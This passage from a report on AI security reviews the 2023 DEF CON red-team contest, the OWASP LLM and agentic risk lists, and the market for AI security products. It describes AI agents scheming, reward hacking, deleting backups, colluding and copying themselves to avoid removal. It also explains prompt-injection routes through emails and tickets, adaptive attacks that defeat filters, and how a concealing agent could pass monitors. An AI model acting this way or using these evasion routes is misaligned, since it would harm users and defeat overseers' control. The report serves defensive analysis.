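Some people who broke chatbots partly agreed with the sceptics. The interviewee who described the story website saw little problem with a user coaxing a rude remark out of a private chatbot if nobody else read it, but he objected to people tricking social media bots into insulting others. Inie and colleagues made a similar distinction. Someone who spends twenty messages goading a model into a slur is unlikely to be shocked by it, but a model that reveals confidential information is dangerous even if it takes twenty messages. The sceptics were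 therefore right about many of the screenshots shared in 2022. Their objection fails when the output reaches someone who didn't ask for it or contains something the user had no right to see.

### The public contest at DEF CON

In August 2023 thousands of people queued to attack chatbots in the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Three people organised it. Sven Cattell had founded AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that runs events at the convention. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the design of the challenges, had run a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter and co-founded the non-profit Humane Intelligence. Austin Carson ran SeedAI, which campaigns for wider access to AI.

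AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* says Cattell hoped that a contest needing only plain English would draw more security people into machine-learning security. The field was hard to enter because it required knowledge of both subjects, and in 2022 few people from the security world knew much about machine learning. After ChatGPT came out, strangers were posting its failures online every day, and to the companies' lawyers and press officers the hackers of AI Village seemed to be doing the same thing. By the end of January the organisers had decided to cancel. Carson revived the idea with a trial for thirty students at a festival in Texas, and White House support then helped to bring in the companies. Alan Mislove's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), written for the White House, described the resulting contest as the first public event of its kind.

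Eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supplied models. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of the 21 challenges as possible. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 6,384 submissions for grading, of which 2,702 were accepted as successful.

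The challenges covered concerns from several fields. In one, participants had to extract a hidden credit card number, and in another they had to persuade an AI system administrator to grant extra privileges. These two security tasks accounted for about a fifth of all conversations. In most of the other challenges, participants had to elicit false information, bias or bad advice, because the organisers had based the set on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

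According to published results reported by ITPro Today, judges accepted 76% of submissions in which a model made a math error and 61% of those in which it invented a place. They accepted more than half in the two security tasks, but only 20% where participants tried to make a model excuse human rights violations. The familiar trick of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false premise was far more effective. When one participant asked how being the world's biggest iron producer affected Qatar's economy, the chatbot praised the country's large reserves of ore. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe.

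According to the contest's final report, as summarized in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), people tend to chat with a language model and tell it about their preferences, much as a hacker does when manipulating it. An innocent user can therefore steer a chatbot into a false answer by accident. If intent is the test, the same conversation would be a security problem when a contestant steers the chatbot deliberately and a safety problem when a user at home does so unknowingly.

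Participants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, so 76% is the share of claimed successes that the judges accepted, not the share of sums the models got wrong. The models were also hard to compare, since some had little safety training while others had extra protective layers. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* later acknowledged that the single examples collected in such contests can show testers where to look but are not a proper evaluation. It asked participants in 2024 to show a statistical tendency instead.

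A few days after the 2023 event, CyberScoop observed that no industry existed to test AI systems at this scale and that AI red teaming had few standards. The meaning of "AI red teaming" is still disputed, but the contests have grown. In one run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK's AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models over a month and succeeded 62,000 times, or about 3% of the time (Gray Swan, 2025). The targets by then were AI agents, which can do more damage than chatbots.

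### Designing for failure

Prompt injection has no known equivalent of the database programmer's fix. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned engineers against relying on the comparison with SQL injection that gave prompt injection its name. He wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" within a prompt, and he thought the problem might never be fully solved. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, he urged developers to treat a model as a "confusable deputy". The phrase adapts "confused deputy", an older security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

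The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for ranked lists of software risks, gave similar advice in 2026, when it again placed prompt injection first among the risks of language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP tells designers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. OWASP argued that public databases contain few incidents because companies work hard to stop these attacks, so the count understates the risk. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because few attackers are interested.

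Under this advice, much of the work falls to people who design permissions and connections between systems, which security engineers were doing long before language models. Better training can still make attacks succeed less often, but under OWASP's rule a designer may not depend on it. The designer of the accounts clerk's summariser would not let it send mail or make payments, so a hostile email could not directly cause either. The email could still put a false bank account in the summary, so the clerk would have to telephone the supplier before paying.

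## The OWASP lists of AI risks, 2023 to 2026

The third edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks in software built on language models, advises designing software on the assumption that attackers will eventually fool the model. OWASP had been publishing a similar list for websites for about twenty years. The AI version gave security staff shared names for new problems, and it gradually added failures that involve no attacker.

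### A format borrowed from web security

An OWASP Top 10 ranks ten kinds of weakness in one type of software. Each entry explains how the weakness arises, how someone might exploit it and what a developer can do about it. Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders, wrote the first list in the early 2000s for programmers who were building websites but knew little about securing them.

People outside OWASP soon found uses for the web Top 10. The security standard for businesses that take card payments directed developers to OWASP's guidance, which gave auditors something to check. Penetration testers sorted their findings under the list's headings, and customers could ask suppliers how their products dealt with the ten risks. OWASP had not designed the list for this, and a product that passes on all ten can still have other weaknesses that let an attacker in. In the 2021 edition, OWASP described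 the list as mainly a way to raise awareness, but acknowledged that organisations had used it as a de facto standard from the start.

The AI list began with Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security, who describes its origin in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on the subject. In spring 2023 he found plenty of research on AI security in general but little organised work on language models. He collected papers and blog posts, had ChatGPT summarise them, then showed it some entries from the web list and asked for a draft in the same format. He sent the draft to Williams, then Contrast's chief technology officer, without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it. Williams encouraged him to continue.

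Wilson produced this first version alone over a weekend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, and OWASP approved the project in May. Volunteers proposed more than 45 vulnerabilities, then cut them to ten for version 1.0 that summer. The team had 15 core members and over 100 active contributors, including security specialists, AI researchers and software developers. The companies that make the models did not lead the work. Wilson said the list was for programmers who build language models into their own applications and connect them to important systems and data.

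The contributors ranked the risks by judgement because they had almost nothing else to base a ranking on. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect in the core group, explained that prompt injection came first because developers face it whichever model they use and however they use it. Insecure plugin design came seventh because it affects only applications with plugins, the add-on tools of the time. Ranking risks this way reflects how many applications are exposed to a weakness, not how often anyone exploits it.

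The list spread quickly. The US Department of Health and Human Services cited a draft in a July 2023 advisory, before version 1.0 was out. Google's guidance for Android developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, takes its account of that risk from OWASP. By early 2024 the project had over 600 contributing experts from more than 130 companies, by OWASP's count. In September 2026 it announced that it had passed 30,000 members, but these are members of a LinkedIn group, so the figure is a better measure of interest than of work done.

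### Three editions compared

OWASP published the second edition in November 2024 under the title "2025" and the third in early August 2026. The table lists each risk by its 2026 name, with its rank in each edition.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | The application reveals private or confidential data to people with no right to it |
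| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | A model, dataset or software package from elsewhere is unsafe |
| Data and model poisoning ("training data poisoning" in 2023) | 3 | 4 | 5 | An attacker corrupts what the model learns from or looks up |
| Unbounded consumption ("model denial of service" in 2023) | 4 | 10 | 6 | Missing limits let someone run up costs, block the service or clone the model |
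| Misinformation ("overreliance" in 2023) | 9 | 9 | 7 | A false but credible answer misleads a person or sets off a wrong action |
| Hidden context exposure ("system prompt leakage" in 2025) | – | 7 | 8 | Users extract instructions or other text that the application keeps out of sight |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 | Flaws in a searchable document store leak its contents or let attackers alter them |
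| Improper output handling ("insecure output handling" in 2023) | 2 | 5 | 10 | Another program uses the model's output without checking it |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – | Add-on tools accept unsafe requests from the model |
| Model theft | 10 | – | – | Someone copies a private model |

The 2025 edition dropped plugin design and model theft as separate entries, but other entries cover parts of both. Excessive agency covers the tools a model can use, and unbounded consumption covers attackers who query a model enough to build a copy from its answers.

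One of the two new entries reflected the spread of applications that search a store of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and add them to the prompt. The store represents each passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that the software can find passages close in meaning to the question. If several customers share a store and the software does not check who may see which document, one customer's question can bring up another customer's files.

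The other new entry, system prompt leakage, annoyed some specialists. A system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which the application sends to the model with every request. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang thought the discussion was decent but the name was confusing. In rharang's view, the danger was that developers put sensitive things in system prompts because they believed the prompts were secret, when they were "basically public". OWASP moved towards this view in 2026. It widened the entry to cover tool descriptions, retrieved policy documents and anything else in the prompt that the user doesn't see, and told developers to assume that people will discover all of it.

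The meaning of denial of service had changed even earlier. An attack on an ordinary website tries to overload it, whereas an attack on a language model can leave the service running and drive up the bill. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* calls this "denial of wallet". Agents make it worse because one request can set off a long chain of operations. Eilon Cohen, head of research at Pillar Security, told the security company ReversingLabs that the chain might run to hundreds of operations, with failed steps repeating. He added that an agent stuck in a loop uses up the budget too, even without an attack.

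Improper output handling has fallen furthest, from second place to last in three years. It is the entry closest to ordinary web security. If a model writes a database command and the application runs it unchecked, an attacker who influences the model can attack the database. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, said the entry fell in 2026 because everything above it had become more urgent, not because it had become safer. One of the ten risks will always rank last, even if all of them are growing, so a fall in rank is no reason for a company to stop checking its models' outputs.

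### Excessive agency

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in 2026. OWASP defines it by its three causes, which are excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* illustrates them with an assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the developer has installed a ready-made mail tool that can also send them. A hostile email makes the model search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

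The developer could have prevented this by using a tool that only reads mail, which would have removed the unneeded function. A read-only login would have removed the unneeded permission, and requiring the user to press "send" would have removed the unneeded autonomy. None of these measures requires the model to recognise the attack. OWASP also tells developers not to let the model decide whether an action is allowed. The system that receives the request should check it against its own rules. OWASP lists logging and limits on the number of actions lower down, as ways to reduce the damage.

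OWASP added little to this entry in 2026. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a Japanese technology company's column that compares the editions closely, concludes that a risk people had already described had now shown up in practice. OWASP added more about agents to the prompt injection entry. In one new example, an attacker writes instructions in a support ticket or software bug list, where outsiders may post but which staff trust. When an employee's assistant reads the ticket, it acts with the employee's access and can copy out a private database that the attacker could not have reached.

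Wilson argues that the hardest problems now lie outside the model. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his advice: read-only tools instead of general connectors, requests that carry only the user's own access rights, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. Constantin also points out that Wilson works for the security company Exabeam. His co-leader on the 2026 edition, Rock Lambros, directs AI standards at Zenity, according to OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI*. Zenity sells security for agents, and one of its founders praised the new ranking in OWASP's press release. These interests are a reason to be cautious about the order of the list, but they matter less for the advice, since a company can give its agents less access without buying anything.

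Larry Maccherone, who runs the software company Lumenize, rejects the ranking on other grounds. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own security flaws, and that restricting this agency would leave companies with a less capable and less secure system. He also expects security staff to respond to OWASP's advice by adding ever more approval steps. He argues that this won't work because an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather detect failures fast and have the system adapt.

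Limiting an agent's access doesn't depend on predicting its behaviour, which, as Maccherone rightly says, nobody can review the way they review a fixed program. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and identity software, argued in the same article that permissions can be fixed even when the model is unpredictable, so a fooled agent can expose only the records it has permission to reach. Maccherone's objection is stronger for jobs that need wide access, such as repairing a company's whole software system, because even the least privilege that will do the job may be enough to destroy the system.

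### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked the experts' vote against reports of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and found that 6,639 of the incidents, or 86%, had enough detail to sort. Wilson gave these figures to ReversingLabs. In its press release, OWASP (2026) referred only to thousands of incidents.

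The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Invicti, which sells security testing, quotes the document at length in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and describes the weighting as deliberately conservative. The project leaders wanted the incident data to be able to move an entry up or down when it disagreed widely with the vote, but they did not want one noisy year of data to overrule hundreds of practitioners.

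OWASP's web list, by contrast, has relied mostly on data. For the 2021 edition, OWASP chose eight of the ten categories from data and two from a survey of practitioners, which was meant to catch risks too new to appear in the data. The data came from companies that test software, which reported how many of the applications they examined had each flaw. Such tests can find weaknesses that no criminal has used, whereas a public incident database includes only events that happened and were reported.

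The practitioner vote and the incident record were closest on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. They differed most on misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but which ranked near the top in the incident record. OWASP moved it up two places, to seventh. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the list on incidents alone.

Averaging the ranks, with the vote weighted three to one over the record, would not have kept prompt injection on top. Prompt injection was outside the top ten in the record, so even if it came first in the vote, its average would be 3.5 at best (three-quarters of 1 plus one-quarter of 11). If sensitive information disclosure came second in both, its average would be 2, and it would take first place. So OWASP either combined some other kind of score, with prompt injection far ahead in the vote, or made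 an allowance for prompt injection. Invicti's account suggests an allowance, since it gives OWASP's explanation for the low count as the main reason the entry stayed first. ReversingLabs, however, reports that the three-to-one weighting settled every place on the list.

### Why the record contains so few prompt injections

OWASP attributes the low count to companies' efforts to stop these attacks, and calls this a "defense effect". If that is right, the low count doesn't mean that companies can stop defending against them.

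This argument would fit almost any evidence. OWASP takes a low count as proof that people are fighting prompt injection, but it could also have taken a high count as proof that prompt injection is dangerous. It does not treat the other entries this way. When misinformation appeared often in the record, OWASP concluded that practitioners had underrated it.

Wilson's own remarks are also hard to reconcile with the defence effect. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and that people in the field now regard prompt injection as being as unavoidable as death and taxes. Testing supports him, since contestants trying to break AI agents have succeeded tens of thousands of times. If models remain this easy to fool, whatever is keeping the count down must be in the systems around them, such as limits on what an agent can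 reach. That is possible, but it would be odd for such limits to prevent most damage from prompt injection in a year when excessive agency, which is the lack of such limits, rose to third with support from the incident data.

Poor recording better explains the low count. Many of the public databases use the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which numbers each known flaw in a software product. In 2023, three years before OWASP had a low count to explain, Sotiropoulos said this system would have to change to cover language models, because many of their weaknesses lie in ordinary language rather than code. If an email tricks a company's private assistant, there may be no faulty product to number, and the company has little reason to publicise the matter. Since 11 September 2026, a new European rule has given manufacturers 24 hours to report a vulnerability that attackers are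 actively exploiting, but it will not fill the gap because, as Constantin notes, it covers products and not the way a company sets up an agent.

Prompt injection may also be recorded under other names. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an engineer's guide to the new edition, describes a diagram in which OWASP arranges the ten risks in rings. Attacks enter at the outer ring. The middle ring contains weaknesses that make an attack worse, including excessive agency and improper output handling, and the centre contains the resulting harms. One attack can therefore involve three entries. For example, if an email tricks an assistant with too much access into leaking a customer list, the victim will report a leak and may never learn about the email. If OWASP's classifiers gave each incident a single label, they would often have labelled the result instead of the cause.

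The experts may have overrated prompt injection. They first ranked it at the top in 2023, when Wilson says the risks were purely theoretical, and people who have since learned the subject from OWASP's list have learned its ranking too. Many of them also work on preventing prompt injection. Patel observed that the vote shows what practitioners worry about, while the data show what has caused harm. Criminals may not need to trick an AI assistant by email while they can still steal passwords by ordinary means.

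Poor recording is the best supported of these explanations, but it shows only that the count is a bad measure, not that the vote was right. If anything justifies the top place, it is Sotiropoulos's original reason, that the weakness affects every application that reads text from strangers. OWASP could learn more from the kind of data it used for the web list. Testers could report how many of the AI applications they examined would obey a planted instruction, and how much harm that could do. Those results would not depend on whether criminals had tried the attack or victims had noticed it.

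### Failures with no attacker

Lin and colleagues would call a failure a security problem only if an adversary meant harm. OWASP doesn't apply that test. Its definition of prompt injection includes input from a legitimate user that accidentally changes the model's behaviour. Its definition of excessive agency covers damage from unexpected or ambiguous outputs as well as manipulated ones. An agent in a loop can cause unbounded consumption without an attacker.

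Misinformation is the entry furthest from conventional security. The 2023 version, overreliance, was about people who trusted a chatbot too much. By 2026 OWASP was more concerned with wrong answers that other software acts on. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reviews a company's code and files an urgent report about a serious flaw that doesn't exist, so an engineer spends three hours looking for it. Nobody attacked the assistant, and an AI researcher would call the error a hallucination and regard it as a problem of accuracy, or of safety if someone got hurt.

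Security staff seem to have wanted this wider scope. Wilson has said he was surprised when they asked the project for guidance on safety and bias. OWASP now describes the project's subject as "security and safety concerns" in *Identifying and tackling the risks of Gen AI systems and applications*. A company that buys a chatbot may have only its security staff to ask about these issues, since it is likely to have a security department but much less likely to employ an alignment researcher.

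Eric went through OWASP's remedies for all ten entries and found that six relied on the same measures: give the system as little access as possible, have other systems check permissions, and check the output at the point of use. These measures apply equally well to attacks and accidents. They help less with misinformation, because a model needs no special access to write a false summary. For that risk, OWASP advises developers to make the model rely on authoritative sources and to verify its claims before acting on them.

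### The agentic list and its rogue agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, written with more than 100 contributors, according to OWASP's *Resources Library*. OWASP explains in the 2026 edition of its older LLM list that this list covers a model that is one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, using tools and memory and affecting other systems. OWASP advises companies that use agents to consult both.

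Most of the ten entries on the agentic list describe attacks, or weaknesses that attackers can use. In order, the entries are hijacking of an agent's goals, misuse of its tools, abuse of its identity and privileges, compromised components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, failures that cascade from one agent to the next, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

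OWASP defines rogue agents as malicious or compromised agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope and act harmfully, deceptively or parasitically towards the people and agents around them. Each action may look legitimate on its own, which makes the pattern hard to catch with fixed rules. A prompt injection or a tampered component may cause the initial drift, but OWASP limits this entry to what happens after the drift begins and covers the original intrusion in the other nine entries.

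The examples come largely from alignment research. One is goal drift and scheming, in which an agent appears to comply while it pursues hidden aims. Another is reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues illustrated in 2016 with a cleaning robot that switches off its own cameras. In OWASP's example, an agent deletes backups to save money. Agents may also collude, copy themselves to avoid removal, or take over a trusted workflow. The definition fits these examples imperfectly. An agent that deletes backups because someone told it to cut costs is doing what its instructions rewarded, and is neither malicious nor compromised.

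OWASP recommends that companies keep tamper-proof logs of what agents do, confine the agents to separate zones with limited access, and watch for unusual behaviour, if necessary by using other agents to monitor them. Companies should also be able to shut an agent down and cancel its credentials at once. Each agent should have a cryptographic identity and a signed statement of its expected tools and goals, so that other software can compare its actions with the statement. An agent that has misbehaved should be used again only after new checks and human approval.

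None of these measures concerns how the model was trained. OWASP does not tell companies to ask their supplier what behaviour the training rewarded, whether the model learned to cheat on its tests, or how the developer looked for deception before release. This is understandable because the list's readers include hospitals and shops that buy access to a model and can cancel a password but can't retrain the model.

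The omission still limits what the measures can do. If a model has learned to satisfy the letter of its instructions at the expense of their purpose, shutting down one agent will not remove that tendency from the next agent built on the same model. A watchdog built on that model may share it. Software can compare an agent's actions with the signed statement of goals its designers wrote, but it cannot detect the goals the agent learned, so an agent that conceals its aims and uses only its permitted tools will pass the check.

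Alignment researchers would start with the training that produced the behaviour, but so far they can't guarantee the result either. A company deciding today how much access to give an agent is therefore better off using OWASP's measures than waiting for a model that doesn't need them. The entry doesn't include a way for a company that sees an agent misbehave to report it to the developer, who could correct the cause.

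### From a list to a standard

In September 2026 OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard covers enforcement while an agent is running, whereas a Top 10 lists risks without giving developers a common way to build the controls. According to OWASP's library, the standard aims to let people inspect and trace agents, and attach monitoring and controls to them, wherever the agents run. In principle, a company with agents from several suppliers could then stop a forbidden action the same way in all of them.

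OWASP has meanwhile published more guidance. The 2026 LLM list has an appendix mapping its ten entries to nine other frameworks, including MITRE's ATLAS and the US government's framework for managing AI risk, so that an auditor who uses one of them can find the matching entry. A separate OWASP "crosswalk" links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to the controls in outside frameworks. Another OWASP project, the AI Exchange, has its own guide to AI security. According to the AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, OWASP gave both projects "flagship" status in March 2025.

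## The market for AI security products, 2019 to 2026

Companies can now buy products that help them follow much of OWASP's advice. Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist who maintains a public catalogue of such products with Sounil Yu, counted 239 for defending AI systems. Almost half protect the data that passes through a model in use, such as users' prompts and the documents the model looks up. Start-ups developed many of the early products. CalypsoAI started in 2018, Robust Intelligence in 2019, Lakera in 2021 and Protect AI in 2022, and larger firms have since bought all four.

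### What the products check and what they miss

Engineers often download a model from a public website instead of training their own. In some common formats, the file can hold program code as well as the model's weights, and that code runs when someone loads the file. A model scanner reads the file without loading it and looks for commands that a model doesn't need, such as one that opens a connection to an outside server. It can also check whether anyone has altered the file since its publisher released it. But a scanner will probably miss a backdoor that an attacker trained into the weights, because the weights are ordinary numbers and the file contains no suspicious code. It also cannot check a model that a company uses over the internet, because the company never has the file.

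Filters, which sellers also call guardrails or AI firewalls, check the text going into and out of a model. A filter scores how closely each request resembles an attack, often using a smaller model trained on earlier attacks. If the score is above a threshold, the filter blocks the request or alerts someone. It also checks the model's answers and can remove material such as card numbers. Lakera's filter draws on data from Gandalf, a public game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Check Point, Lakera's new owner, describes this data as more than 80 million attack patterns.

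A filter can stop familiar attacks and leaks of data that has a recognisable form. It has much more trouble with an email that mentions in passing that the personnel department has agreed to share a file, because nothing in the wording shows whether the department agreed. Filters also bring risks of their own. In a buyer's guide, Zeltser recommends asking which prompts and other data would leave the company, and what would happen to the application if the seller's service went down. During such an outage, the company would have to choose between running the application unprotected and switching it off.

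Automated red-teaming tools send many test attacks to a model or a finished application. Another program judges the replies and reports which attacks worked. The tool doesn't stop attacks itself, so it is useful only if someone can fix what it finds. It helps when a developer switches to a newer model, because it can repeat every attack overnight. A clean report shows only that those attacks failed, and an attacker may try others.

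Large companies often don't know which AI systems they have, because one department may have signed up for a chatbot without telling anyone and another may have left a test model running. Inventory products search the company's cloud accounts, software and network traffic for models and AI services, then check their settings against a set of rules. They might find, for example, a model that anyone on the internet can use without a password. Vendors call this AI security posture management (AI-SPM), and it was a main attraction of Protect AI for its buyer, Palo Alto Networks, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks To Acquire Protect AI For Deeper Push Into AI-SPM*. An inventory won't include a chatbot that an employee uses on a private phone, and it can't show whether a correctly configured assistant will follow instructions in a hostile email.

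Gateways stand between an agent and its tools. When the agent tries to send an email or change a record, the gateway checks the agent's identity and permissions, then allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. Related products give each agent its own login, which staff can cancel if the agent misbehaves. OWASP recommends this approach against excessive agency, and it can work even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. But it can't prevent misuse of access that the agent needs. For example, an agent that answers clients' emails must be able to send email, so it can still send a client something private.

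Gateways also depend on sensible rules. Zeltser quotes Frank Wang, a writer on the security industry, as saying that the industry has not "even fully figured out what guardrails we should be enforcing". Rules are especially hard to write when one agent passes a task to another. For example, staff who cancel an agent's login need to know whether the tasks it has already handed on will stop too.

Most products do several of these jobs. The catalogue classifies only 16 of its 239 products as having a single use, and about a third of the uses it lists are peripheral to what the product was built for. Some products also address problems other than attacks. Fiddler AI advertises one set of filters against invented facts, safety violations and jailbreaks, so a security department that buys it takes on some safety work. Almost none of the products change what a model has learned. An exception is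 Hirundo, which sells a way to make a model "unlearn" something.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's chatbot gets 1,000,000 requests a month and 100 of them are attacks. The company buys a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Each month, the filter catches 95 attacks and misses 5. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Of its 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or 0.94%.

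At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them takes about 840 hours, roughly a month's work for five people. The reviewers will see about 105 false alarms for every real one, and they probably won't read the last hundred as carefully as the first. The company could avoid this work by having the filter block everything it flags, but that would block 9,999 legitimate requests a month.

Most of the filter's alarms in this example are false because attacks are rare, not because the filter is bad. If 10,000 of the million requests were attacks, it would raise 9,500 real alarms and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half would be real. A filter is therefore more useful on a system that people attack constantly. A company can also apply it only to requests that lead to a payment or an outgoing email, which leaves fewer harmless requests to flag.

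A seller could truthfully report much better results for the same filter by testing it on 10,000 requests, half of them attacks. It would catch 4,750 attacks and raise only 50 false alarms, so 99% of its alarms would be real. Check Point claims that Lakera's product detects more than 98% of attacks, with false positives below 0.5%. At exactly those rates, the chatbot in the example would produce 98 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% would be real. For half the alarms to be real, a filter that catches 95% of attacks could flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

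Some advertised figures are even less informative. A sponsor's entry in OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* credits the security company Straiker with "99% detection accuracy". If accuracy means the share of all requests that a filter classifies correctly, a filter that never raised an alarm would score 99.99% in the example above, because it would misclassify only the 100 attacks. Buyers would learn more from the number of false alarms in a week of their own traffic.

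### How filters fare against persistent attackers

A catch rate of 95% also sounds safer than it is, because an attacker can try again. If each new attack independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, someone who sends 20 different attacks has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

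The most direct evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. One of the twelve was a detector from Protect AI, so the result applies to the kind of filter that companies sell as well as to academic prototypes.

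The figure of about 3% from Gray Swan's contest looks far more reassuring because it is the success rate per attempt. The two results are compatible because a skilled person who keeps trying usually succeeds, even though most single attacks fail.

Most companies don't face expert attackers every day, so a filter that stops attacks copied from the internet may prevent a lot of trouble, even if an expert could get past it. But such a filter is a poor reason to give an agent more access, because experts are the most likely to exploit that access. The twelve defences did not include gateways, which limit what an agent can do without needing to recognise an attack. The main weakness of gateways is likely to be rules that allow too much, which a company can check for itself.

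### Large firms buy the start-ups

CX Today's *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-Focused Security Startup* reports that the networking company Cisco had been investing in Robust Intelligence for two years before deciding to buy it. Robust Intelligence sold an AI firewall and automated tests. Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024) says the purchase closed on 24 September 2024, although another Cisco page gives October. Cisco wanted to build the start-up's checks into network products that already carried its customers' data. Most of the other large purchases followed within about a year.

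| Buyer | Start-up | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Completed September 2024 | Not disclosed |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Completed 22 July 2025 | $634.5 million |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Completed 5 September 2025 | About $180 million |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | Announced 11 September 2025, since completed | $180 million |
| Check Point | Lakera | Announced September 2025, since completed | Not disclosed; press estimate $300 million |
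| OpenAI | Promptfoo | Planned purchase announced March 2026 | Not disclosed |

Press estimates of acquisition prices can be well off. Calcalist's *SentinelOne announces Prompt Security acquisition, expands into GenAI security* put the deal at $250 million, but SentinelOne paid about $180 million in cash and shares, according to Reuters' *SentinelOne Inc. Completes $180 Million Prompt Security Acquisition with Cash and Stock* (2025), published after the deal closed. Reports had put Protect AI's price at up to $700 million. The $300 million price for Lakera is also an estimate. It would equal more than $4 million for each of the 70 employees counted in Globes' *Check Point buys Swiss AI security co Lakera*.

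Early investors in these companies did well. CalypsoAI had raised $43.2 million in total, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 boosts AI security capabilities with acquisition of CalypsoAI* (2025), and sold to F5 for about four times that. But the sums were modest for the buyers. F5, which sells equipment for running and protecting websites, told its own investors that the deal would have no material effect on its revenue or operating results.

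Palo Alto Networks, best known for its firewalls, valued Protect AI's technology at $70 million in its annual report. It recorded $515.8 million of the purchase price as goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of the assets an accountant can identify. It attributed the goodwill mainly to Protect AI's workforce and the expected benefits of combining the two companies' technology. It also issued $106.5 million in share awards to replace those that Protect AI's staff already held, but counted only $27.1 million of this towards the price and treated the rest as pay for future work. Goodwill makes up much of the price of many young software companies, so these figures don't prove that the staff were worth more than the product. But they suggest that people with this expertise were scarce enough for a large security firm to spend heavily on keeping them.

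After the purchase, Palo Alto Networks (2025) offered model scanning, inventories, red teaming, filters and agent security in a single platform. Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, became a vice-president in charge of the platform. A security department that already bought its firewalls from Palo Alto Networks could now buy AI security from the same company. In Abbott's terms, this strengthens the security profession's claim to the work, because an employer that pays for AI protection from its security budget will probably expect its security staff to run it.

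Acquisitions by established firms may make AI security less distinct from the rest of cybersecurity. Zeltser cites Mike Privette's analysis of three years of funding, in which AI security accounted for 9% of cybersecurity funding deals but 3% of the money. These figures overstate the market for protecting AI, because Privette included products that use AI to protect other things. Privette thinks established firms are absorbing the field, much as they absorbed cloud security. Acquirers already own more than one in ten of the products in Zeltser's catalogue. Start-ups had fewer opportunities from the outset where an AI asset resembled something older. For instance, companies that checked ordinary program code extended their products to code written by AI.

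The purchases continued in 2026. Palo Alto Networks bought Portkey, which makes a gateway for AI applications, and completed its purchase of Koi. By March, the cloud security firm Zscaler owned SPLX, and CrowdStrike, which protects companies' computers, owned Pangea.

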